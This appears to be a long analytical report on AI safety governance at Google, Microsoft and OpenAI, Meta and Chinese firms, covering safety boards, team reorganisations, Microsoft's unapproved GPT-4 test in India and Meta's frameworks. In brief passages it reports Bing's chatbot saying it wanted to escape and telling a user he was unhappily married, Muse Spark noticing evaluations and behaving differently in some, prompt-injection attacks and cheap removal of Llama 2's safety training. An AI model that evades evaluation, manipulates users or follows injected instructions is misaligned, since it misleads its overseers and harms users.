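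Google's denial about London is hard to accept in full. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu and the head of a major coding project had both moved to California. People familiar with the matter said that running a lab on two continents had complicated decisions and frustrated researchers, so Google had a practical reason to put its leaders in one place. Hassabis and much of the leadership stayed in London, but those in charge of Gemini are now mostly in California.

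The promise of research autonomy may be true and still not address what worried the staff, because a lab can choose its own research while its parent decides which customers get the results. Before August, Kavukcuoglu answered to Hassabis, who answered to Pichai. Now Kavukcuoglu answers to Pichai directly, and Hassabis gives advice. Gemini staff who want to slow a release can appeal to one fewer senior executive with formal authority. How much this matters depends on how often Hassabis used that authority to resist Google. In at least one case, the Pentagon deal, he either didn't try or didn't succeed.

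The new management was also under pressure to move faster. Sergey Brin had told hundreds of DeepMind employees in April that the lab needed to speed up, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). Kavukcuoglu assured staff that the lab's mission to build AI responsibly hadn't changed, but said they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

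### The responsibility team leaves the lab

Later that month Google told about 90 people on DeepMind's AI responsibility team that they would move to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal first reported the move after reviewing an internal email. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September. The other published accounts repeat Woo's report and don't independently confirm it.

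The team tests whether models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Some of this work is directly relevant to release decisions under Google DeepMind's safety framework.

Team members feared that the move would make their research less independent and limit their access to the people developing Gemini. Without that access, they might not know which questions to ask or might miss a threat. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in the lab, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

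Google answered that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Two years earlier it had moved responsibility staff in the opposite direction. Testers outside the lab might be more independent of the people they are judging, but a lobbying division is unlikely to provide that independence. Walker, who heads the division, had defended the Pentagon deal to staff, and his job includes persuading governments that Google's AI is safe.

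Safety and policy already overlapped to some extent at Google DeepMind. Tom Lue, a vice president there, oversees its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue* page. The 90 staff, however, now work outside the lab.

Google hasn't publicly listed the safety teams that stayed. Accounts of the transfer don't mention the researchers who study how to keep future AI systems under human control, so they presumably remain in the lab. If so, Google has separated the people who work on the risk of losing control of a model from the people who test whether it could help someone build a weapon. The two groups use different methods, but both need early access to the same models.

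Google released its first Gemini 4 models that autumn, and there is no public evidence that the transfer weakened the testing. Outsiders could notice if a model card lacked results on biological weapons or came out late. The staff had warned that testers who no longer worked beside the developers might fail to think of the right test, and outsiders would have much more trouble noticing that.

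## How did Microsoft handle safety across OpenAI and its own labs?

OpenAI is a partner in which Microsoft holds a stake, so unlike Google's two labs, it can refuse anything its contracts don't require. But this didn't give OpenAI control over how Microsoft used its models. In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board.

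### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI trains its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft builds those models into its own products, so either company could release a dangerous model. The two set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Its procedures date from 2021, before any law required them, according to a paper that Microsoft (2023) wrote for Britain's AI Safety Summit.

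The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. If a model reached one, the board had to examine it before its first release or before a later deployment, such as in a search engine. Staff documented the model's risks and how they had tested for them, and the review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product alone, because it could add filters and other safeguards at that stage. Several models, including GPT-4, had gone through the joint process by late 2023.

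On paper, the board did well on two of the four tests applied to Google's boards, since it reviewed models before release and received detailed information about them. Its independence is more doubtful. Microsoft described the board without naming its members, mentioning any outsiders or explaining what would happen if the companies disagreed. If only the two companies had seats, every member worked for a business that wanted the product to succeed. DeepMind's proposed 3-3-3 board would have had three outsiders to break a tie.

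The quality of the reviews is also uncertain. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, testified in court that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, The Verge, 2026). She compared building AI models to alchemy because nobody had a settled way to test whether a model was safe.

### The test in India

The first public sign of the test was a complaint from India in November 2022 about a Bing chatbot's behaviour. It attracted little attention until the following February, when Fortune (2023) reported that Indian users had apparently run into the chatbot's problems months before its official launch. Microsoft then acknowledged testing earlier chat models in India. Semafor criticised the company for not disclosing this at first and for not saying what it had learned from users there.

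In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing had contained GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. He said he had heard that Microsoft didn't get the safety board's approval for the test. By his account, the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

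Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied Kokotajlo's second-hand account. He said the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. At the time, the denial made the account look weak. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described it as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and predicted that readers looking for dramatic revelations would be disappointed.

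Later reporting supports Kokotajlo's account. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they reported that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 in Bing in India, against OpenAI's advice and without the board's clearance.

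If they are right, Shaw may have had bad information. Only a few teams at Microsoft could see the code and weights of OpenAI's models, according to Lokmat Times's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, so other staff could easily have been wrong about which model an old test used. But a proper review would have left a record that Shaw could check. His mention of a predecessor to the joint board is slightly odd, because Microsoft had dated the board's procedures to 2021, though the companies may only have changed the board's name.

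The harm from the test was probably small. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed the model before the board evaluated it. She didn't think that model posed a huge risk, but said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her argument is persuasive, because a company that can skip the review whenever a model seems harmless has to judge the risk before anyone has reviewed it.

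OpenAI may also have treated safety board review as optional, as Microsoft did. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass a safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reported that their expert on nonprofit governance criticised that conduct, but only on the assumption that the lawyers could prove it.

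The trial didn't settle any of this. The judge had warned lawyers not to turn the case into a debate about AI safety, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted the verdict, dismissing Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The trial also doesn't seem to have produced a Microsoft email or review file showing who approved the Indian test. Microsoft's lawyers mostly tried to distance the company from the events, and Lopatto noted that they kept asking witnesses to confirm that Microsoft hadn't been present.

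### The Bing launch

Microsoft launched its new Bing to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard. The new Bing ran partly on GPT-4, as Microsoft (2023) explained that April in an account of its safety work on the product.

OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft about putting an early version of GPT-4 into Bing, because it could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. The warning became public only in June, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* summarizes that report. The warning was accurate, though OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to want a delay, since it hadn't yet offered GPT-4 to its own customers.

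Within days, the chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it loved him and that he wasn't happily married. Such problems tended to occur in long conversations, so Microsoft limited users to five messages per chat and 50 per day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*.

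Microsoft thought this kind of discovery was unavoidable. Yusuf Mehdi, who ran its consumer marketing, told Axios that month that laboratory work alone could never perfect a product and that a company had to "test it with people". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the remark. Microsoft had also tested the product before launch. Its paper for the British summit describes working with OpenAI on extensive attempts to break the model, followed by several rounds of attacks on Bing itself. The paper lists limits on conversation length among Microsoft's steps to manage risk, but does not mention that the launch had gone wrong first.

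Mehdi's argument is weaker because Microsoft had already tested a chatbot on the public in India. Limiting conversation length was quick and didn't require a new model, so Microsoft could have done it before the launch if it had learned more from the Indian test. One complaint is easy to miss in a large trial, but OpenAI's warning should have given Microsoft a reason to look for others.

The warning about Bing came from OpenAI, a separate company that had built the model and whose staff didn't answer to Microsoft's managers. Microsoft launched anyway, as Google did with Bard over its own employees' objections. This suggests that competition with Google mattered more than whether the critics were insiders or outsiders.

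### The ethics and society team

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its whole ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. Platformer broke the story in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, but Microsoft had moved many of them to other parts of the company before the layoffs. Drawing on Platformer's reporting, Mackie (2023) writes in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* that chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott were pressing to get OpenAI's models to customers faster.

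Microsoft praised the team's "trailblazing work" and said its product teams now had their own people accountable for its AI principles (Meyer, 2023, *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*). It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and its AI red team. A Responsible AI Council of senior leaders dealt with difficult cases.

Current and former employees told Platformer that the ethics and society team was the one that made sure the principles affected product design. If they were right, Microsoft dismissed the people who helped designers apply the rules while keeping those who wrote them. That makes it easier for daily work to depart from written policy, though specialists inside the product teams may have done the dismissed team's job well enough.

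Accountability inside a product team also has a weakness, because the same managers want to meet the launch date. Microsoft seems to have recognised this. In voluntary commitments that July, Microsoft (2023) promised that experts independent of the product teams would test high-risk systems before deployment. But Scott, who had reportedly pushed for speed, co-chaired the council and could overrule a cautious team much as Google's executives could.

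### Influence over OpenAI's board

Microsoft had another way to affect OpenAI's decisions. When OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, Nadella offered him a job at Microsoft. Altman soon returned to OpenAI, which then needed new directors. Microsoft's executives discussed the candidates by text message. Musk's lawsuit made the messages public, and *‘Strong, strong no’* (2026) describes them.

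Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a video game executive, for OpenAI's board, but Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. Nadella also objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. The people he suggested included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. Microsoft also got an observer seat, which let its representative attend meetings and see confidential information but not vote, according to TechCentral. It gave up the seat the following year.

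An investor that can't give a lab orders may still influence who sits on its board. Nadella testified that he objected to Gordon and Greene because of their links to competitors, and nothing suggests he wanted directors who cared less about safety. But the choice of directors also affected safety. Campbell told the court she had worried that the new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

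### Microsoft's own models

For several years Microsoft depended on OpenAI, a company it didn't control, for its most capable models. In March 2024 it hired Suleyman and most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection. In August 2025, with the OpenAI partnership still in place, his division at Microsoft began public testing of MAI-1-preview, a language model it had trained itself.

Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI independently. A new agreement, which accompanied OpenAI's financial restructuring and left Microsoft with a stake of about 27 percent, allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners and to keep its right to use OpenAI's models until 2032. In November, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team that would try to build AI that outperforms people while remaining under human control.

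The agreement makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI, so it can more easily turn down an OpenAI model it considers unsafe. It also makes OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, a new competitor to Microsoft's lab. In terms of the race model, each company may now mind the other's success more than it did when OpenAI built the models and Microsoft sold them.

Microsoft says it also reworked its internal Responsible AI Standard and added controls for AI agents in 2025 and 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a February update of a 2025 document, sets out the rules for its most capable models.

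Microsoft first checks a model's general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering, at four points between training and deployment. If these abilities are strong enough, staff test for specific dangers and rate the model low, medium, high or critical on each. A model rated high or critical needs more safeguards, and Microsoft promises not to deploy it until those safeguards bring the rating down to medium. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough.

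It is easy to see how this would work for weapons, because Microsoft can train the model to refuse certain questions. Autonomy is harder because a model counts as high risk if it can complete several days' worth of general human work without help, which customers would also pay for. The framework also lists loss of control and harmful manipulation as dangers, but Microsoft is still working out how to test for them and hasn't set risk levels for either.

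Microsoft, Suleyman's new employer, hasn't adopted the kind of oversight he wanted at DeepMind. Its "Executive Officers", or their delegates, make the final deployment decisions. Outside experts may test a model but have no vote. The Chief Responsible AI Officer (Natasha Crampton, as of Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*) reviews changes to the framework. Internal auditors and the board also provide real oversight, but they too are part of the company.

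### Who decides when the companies disagree?

OpenAI has its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. In May 2024, OpenAI promised not to release a model above "medium" risk until safeguards brought the risk back down, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024). OpenAI has since revised the framework, but the 2024 rule closely resembles Microsoft's present one. The companies differ more in which models their rules cover and who can stop a release.

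| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models it develops | Its own most advanced models, and other developers' models if it retrains them heavily |
| Main condition for release | In 2024, no more than medium risk after safeguards | No more than medium risk after safeguards |
| Who can stop a release | OpenAI's managers, or a safety committee independent of them | Microsoft's Executive Officers or their delegates |

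OpenAI's safety committee is more independent than anything in Microsoft's framework. In September 2024 OpenAI gave it the power to delay a launch until the company addressed its safety concerns, according to Fortune (2024). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, became chair, and Altman had no seat.

Microsoft's framework apparently doesn't cover an OpenAI model that Microsoft sells unchanged. It applies to another company's model if Microsoft retrains it with more than a third of the computing power the developer used to build it. If OpenAI used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to build a model, for example, the limit would be 10²⁵. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Retraining too brief to reach the limit can still weaken a model's refusals. For models outside the framework, Microsoft relies on its broader review of AI products.

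That broader review still lets Microsoft refuse to sell a model. In 2025 it moved quickly to offer models from DeepSeek and from Musk's company xAI. Warren (2025) reports in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* that after xAI's Grok chatbot praised Hitler, Microsoft was more cautious with the next version, Grok 4, and began with a private trial. Microsoft could treat an OpenAI model the same way, though OpenAI could still offer that model to its own users.

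It is less clear what happens if OpenAI wants to wait and Microsoft doesn't. OpenAI can refuse to hand over a model, unless its contract says otherwise, but the reports about the Indian test suggest that its objections may do little to stop Microsoft once Microsoft has a copy. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft may use even models that OpenAI builds after reaching AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails", but the companies' announcement didn't specify who would judge what was appropriate. Microsoft's 2026 framework doesn't mention the joint board, so it provides no way to settle such a dispute either. Unless the unpublished contracts provide one, the public will get a model as soon as the less cautious company decides to offer it.

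## What happened at Meta when research and product labs competed?

Meta owns all its AI labs, so unlike Microsoft it has never needed a partner's agreement to release its main models. Its research and product groups competed for chips and influence, but there is no well-documented case of one rushing out a model to beat the other. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes, and his choices explain much of what Meta released and how.

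### From FAIR to Superintelligence Labs

Facebook, as Meta was then called, founded FAIR in December 2013 and hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and pioneer of neural networks, to run it. FAIR chose its own research topics, but the company changed where the lab reported several times. In 2022 Meta put the lab in Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets, and in January 2024 it moved FAIR under Chris Cox, the chief product officer.

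In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, Zuckerberg created a product group for generative AI under Ahmad Al-Dahle, who also reported to Cox. The group was meant to put AI into apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram, and it soon took over Llama, the family of language models that FAIR had started. The Information reported that year that Llama's original builders had competed for computing power with another Meta team working on a rival model, and that many of them had left.

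On 30 June 2025, Zuckerberg combined the product teams, FAIR and a new lab into Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to his memo, which Fortune (2025) obtained. Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, took charge as chief AI officer, reporting to Zuckerberg. By August Meta was planning its fourth AI reorganisation in six months, according to Huang's *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*.

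That reorganisation produced four units. Wang led a small team called TBD Lab (for "to be determined"), which trains the largest models. FAIR continued under Rob Fergus, with LeCun as chief scientist, and Nat Friedman ran products, according to Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*. The fourth unit handled infrastructure. TBD Lab was deliberately small. Wang had advised Zuckerberg that a few very good researchers mattered more than a large staff, according to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026).

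### Galactica and the first LLaMA

FAIR's usual approach was to publish first and deal with problems later. On 15 November 2022 it released an online demo of Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers and other texts. Users quickly got it to write convincing but false articles, including one on the history of bears in space. FAIR took the demo down after three days, and LeCun complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it".

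FAIR had warned users that Galactica could invent facts, but a warning does little to help people who later read the text without knowing its source. Google's labs had chatbots with the same weakness but had not released them to the public. FAIR seems to have withdrawn the demo because of public criticism, and researchers could still download the model.

FAIR was more careful with LLaMA in February 2023. It released the model's weights only to researchers who applied, under a licence that barred commercial use. Within about a week, someone had posted them on the message board 4chan. The restriction had depended on every recipient keeping the weights private, and Meta could not recall the copies. That June, two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks.

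### Llama 2 and the dispute over openness

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone, including businesses, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed special permission. The product group had trained the chat versions to refuse dangerous requests, and more than 350 people had tried to get around that training.

Many Meta researchers regarded openness itself as a safety norm. Meta (2025) argues that outsiders can inspect an open model and assess its abilities more thoroughly than they can with a model that stays on a company's servers. Openness also prevents a few companies from controlling the technology.

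Critics considered releasing model weights reckless because a company can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards. In October 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of one Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Both sides have a point. The benefits of outside inspection can justify releasing a model that can do little harm, but they hardly make up for the risk if the model can help someone make a weapon.

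Openness also suited Meta's business. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses less than OpenAI by giving a model away, as Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 letter. The safety argument may still be right, but Meta had not yet had to give up much for openness.

### Llama 4 and the public ranking

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. One version, Maverick, took second place on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, though not prominently. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

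Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the questions used to test it. A Meta AI executive said this was "simply not true and we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026).

According to The Decoder, LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026, after leaving Meta, that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. This doesn't contradict Meta's denial that it trained on test questions, because choosing a different version for each test can produce genuine scores that no single model could match.

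LeCun had a motive to criticise the product group. It was FAIR's sibling lab, he hadn't run it, and he was starting a company based on a different approach to AI. His account still fits what LMArena had found. LMArena measures popularity, not safety, but safety results would be just as misleading if a company tested one version and released another.

According to LeCun, Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole product group. Zuckerberg's own account is milder. He said on a podcast that Meta was "not happy with the trajectory" of Llama 4 and that he was prepared to rebuild the team, Witman reports. In both accounts, Llama 4's failure was a reason for the new lab.

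### What happened to the safety staff

Meta had a central Responsible AI team until November 2023, when The Information reported that the company had broken it up. Most members moved to the generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe AI and that the move would help the work reach more products. Google made a similar move five months later, and both moves gave staff more access to the models but less independence.

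Meta also began to automate its pre-launch product reviews. In May 2025 NPR, citing internal documents, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human reviewers for new or complicated ones, but the documents showed it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety. These were mostly reviews of changes to apps such as Instagram, so they are weak evidence about how Meta tested its largest models.

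In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs, affecting FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure but sparing TBD Lab. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Losing researchers weakened FAIR, the group with the strongest habit of publishing its work, but it didn't directly remove a check on releases because FAIR wasn't a safety team.

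LeCun's plan to leave became public in November (Smith, 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun*). The 2025 reorganisation had briefly made Wang his direct superior, though LeCun said Wang didn't direct his work (VnExpress, *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*). Landymore attributes the exit mostly to LeCun's worsening relationship with Zuckerberg and Wang (*Mark Zuckerberg’s Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*). LeCun also doubted that language models could lead to superintelligence, which was now his division's goal.

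### Two versions of the safety framework

Meta published its first frontier safety framework in February 2025, as it had promised at the Seoul summit. It announced a revision on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | The chief AI officer, supported by a director of alignment and risk |
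| Critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" |
| High risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Published evidence | Plans to keep sharing model cards and papers | A safety report for each frontier release |
| Open weights | Meta intends to keep releasing models openly | Meta may share weights if the framework's process allows it |

Meta's rules for critical and high risk changed less than the much weaker-sounding new labels suggest. The old version already let Meta continue once it had reduced a risk enough, and the new one still forbids release until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. Meta did relax one security rule. In 2025 it promised that only a small number of experts would have access to a critical-risk model, but it now promises only tighter access controls.

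Another change made the framework stricter. The 2025 version covered only disasters that people couldn't already cause with "existing tools and resources", which might include a competitor's AI. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* instead uses what people could do without general-purpose AI as the baseline. Meta therefore apparently can't call its own model harmless just because another company has released an equally dangerous one. Google DeepMind's framework still allows that reasoning.

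The weakest part is that Wang leads the team that trains the models, approves their release and supervises the director who assesses their risks. Employees can report violations anonymously, but their reports go to Wang and the director as well as to an internal governance team. Meta also has a company-wide launch review and oversight by its board. Still, Wang was under heavy pressure to produce a successful model. Witman reports that in late 2025 Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, repeatedly took Wang aside to warn that the consequences would be very bad if the model failed.

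### The Muse models

Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's lab, came out on 8 April 2026. Meta kept its weights private. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and moderate or lower with them. With safeguards, the model refused 98 percent of dangerous requests in one biology test.

Meta also disclosed the model's faults. An automated attacker that kept adapting its questions got Muse Spark to break content rules 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 31.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined, which matters because a model might behave better during a test. Meta's follow-up found that this recognition had some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations,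 none of which concerned dangerous capabilities.

The full report is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. Google had taken about as long to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its framework, Meta promises reports "in a timely manner", which sets no deadline. Its report on Muse Spark 1.1, which launched in July, is dated the day of the launch.

Some of the April results soon became more important. Muse Spark was worse than its competitors at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the AI reads. In one set of tests, these attacks succeeded 11.7 percent of the time on Muse Spark and 2 percent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta called these tests of agents "a forward-looking baseline" because users couldn't yet connect the model to their other accounts and tools.

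Five months later Meta, which had newer models by then, launched Muse, an agent that carries out personal tasks. On launch day Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at the lab, published a long explanation of the agent's protections, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026).

### The return to open weights

In August 2026 Meta changed course again. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that had learned from Muse Spark, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights five days earlier, according to Patience's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026).

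Opening Glimmer was easier to justify than opening Muse Spark 1.2. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta's model card, rates Glimmer's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. In its report on the version before Muse Spark 1.2, Meta (2026) relied on safeguards to reduce chemical, biological and cyber risks it couldn't rule out. Some of Meta's safeguards, such as watching for users who repeatedly ask about weapons, work only while the model runs on Meta's servers. Users with the weights could also train away the model's refusals. Meta's April tests for Muse Spark had left out such retraining because users didn't have the weights.

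In the framework, Meta promises to update a model's safety report when the model moves from closed to open release. To be useful, an update would have to include tests in which someone deliberately retrains the model to be dangerous.

In October, Meta offered its next flagship, Muse Wonder, through an API and a coding subscription (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). On launch day, Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026).

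### Rivalry, competitors or Zuckerberg?

Meta's labs did compete, and the rivalry probably lost the company researchers and good ideas. LeCun complained that the product group had made little use of FAIR's newer work. In December 2025 The New York Times reported a further dispute, in which Cox and another senior executive wanted Wang's team to improve Meta's existing apps, while Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. But nobody has reported that one Meta lab dropped a precaution to get ahead of another. Meta entered the special version of Llama 4 in a public ranking against other companies' models.

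Outside competition explains the timing better. Zuckerberg formed the product group soon after ChatGPT came out, and he presented the August 2026 return to open weights partly as a response to Chinese developers. Fortune (2026) adds that Meta may have wanted to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

Google and Meta both hurried to respond to ChatGPT, but Google kept its main models closed and restricted its papers, while Meta gave Llama 2 away. Outside competition alone therefore doesn't explain Meta's choice. Meta's product group took up FAIR's practice of sharing models and extended it to businesses, so the product group's habits didn't simply replace the research lab's.

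Zuckerberg's choices best explain these differences. Muse Spark was closed in April 2026, and by August Meta had promised to open its successor, although Wang still ran the same division and Meta faced many of the same competitors. Patience reports that Zuckerberg's August letter also set out an independent board structure for model releases. If that board can refuse a release Zuckerberg wants, it will have a power that neither FAIR nor Meta's safety staff ever had. But Meta created the board, and Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace Meta's directors.

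## Do Chinese technology groups with competing labs show the same pattern?

As far as outsiders can tell, Chinese technology groups show the same pattern only partly. Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei have all had AI teams whose work overlapped, and Tencent for years routinely had internal teams compete. But there is no well-documented case of one of these teams rushing or delaying a release because of another. The most detailed public dispute between sibling teams, at Huawei, is about whether one of them lied about where its models came from.

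### Horse racing

Chinese technology companies call it "horse racing" when they give several teams the same task and back the winner. The standard example is WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, which came out of a contest between teams in different parts of the company and later gained more than a billion users.

By 2018 Tencent's managers were having doubts about the contests. According to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent seeks to kill silo culture that gave it WeChat*, the contests had created silos that made it harder for teams to share data, ideas and even code. Mark Ren, the chief operating officer, told an internal meeting that team leaders had to cooperate. Matthew Brennan, a consultant who specialises in WeChat, told the newspaper that the contests worked well for consumer apps, because people like choice, but less well for products sold to businesses.

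Internal competition may suit AI models even less. With a messaging app, managers can compare teams by counting users. A model still in development has no users, so managers have to compare test scores, which the teams largely produce themselves. A team can win by building a better model, but also by choosing flattering tests or misdescribing how it built the model. Competition therefore gives teams a reason to misreport the results that managers need to choose between them.

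### Which teams overlapped

Several Tencent teams have worked on language. WeChat's AI group published a language model in 2022, another division developed Hunyuan, now Tencent's main family of models, and Tencent AI Lab did its own research. The teams sometimes cooperated. WeChat's translation team and Tencent AI Lab entered a 2021 machine translation contest together and helped win five first places, according to Tencent Tech's *How Tencent Dominated WMT2021*. But after a 2025 analyst briefing, *Tencent's AI Strategy and WAIC Product Launches*, from the newsletter AI Proem, concluded that internal competition continued and that high-level strategy lagged behind. In January 2026, Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, told staff that the company had been slow on AI (Sun, 2026).

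Alibaba's cloud division develops the Qwen models. Ant Group, a payments company about a third owned by Alibaba, trains a separate family called Ling. Ant has its own management and other shareholders, so the two labs are more like affiliates than divisions of one parent company. Alibaba has also invested in Moonshot, an outside start-up, much as Google invested in Anthropic.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, divides its AI work mostly by function, as Meta did. Its Seed division trains the models and its Flow division builds products such as the Doubao chatbot. An older AI Lab worked alongside Seed until ByteDance reportedly merged it into Seed.

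### The analysis of Huawei's model

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model with 72 billion parameters. Such models use only some of their parts for each word. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch. It said Huawei had copied the smaller model's parts into the larger design and continued training, a technique called upcycling.

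*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in full, and it is simple enough for anyone with the weights to repeat. Each layer of a language model has four grids of numbers, called Q, K, V and O, that control which earlier words it attends to. The researchers measured the standard deviation of the numbers in each grid, which shows how spread out they are. For a model with 48 layers, this gives 48 values for each type of grid, which can be plotted as a curve from the bottom layer to the top. They rescaled each curve to have an average of 0 and a spread of 1, so that only its shape mattered, and then calculated the correlation between the curves of two models, where 1 would mean identical shapes.

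| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen-2.5 14B: Q | 0.867 |
| K | 0.928 |
| V | 0.939 |
| O | 0.973 |
| Average of the four | 0.927 |
| Most pairs among twelve models | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Pairs within the Qwen family | 0.4 to 0.9 |

Yoon and colleagues also tried the method on models whose origins were known. An Nvidia model built on Meta's Llama had nearly the same curves as Llama, and a Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller one had nearly the same curves as the smaller model. Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B also matched closely in another set of grids, the feed-forward layers, where two models from the Qwen family differed considerably.

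This is reasonable evidence of a link, but it is weaker than a correlation of 0.927 sounds. Twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated models match this well by chance, and Yoon and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. Neighbouring layers tend to be alike, so the 48 layers provide far fewer than 48 independent pieces of evidence. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, so similar designs and training methods may produce similar curves without copying. Pangu also splits text into units differently from Qwen, and the analysts could only guess how Huawei would have managed that change. Their suggestion that Huawei's staff probably knew of the misconduct goes well beyond their evidence, because a correlation can't show what anyone knew.

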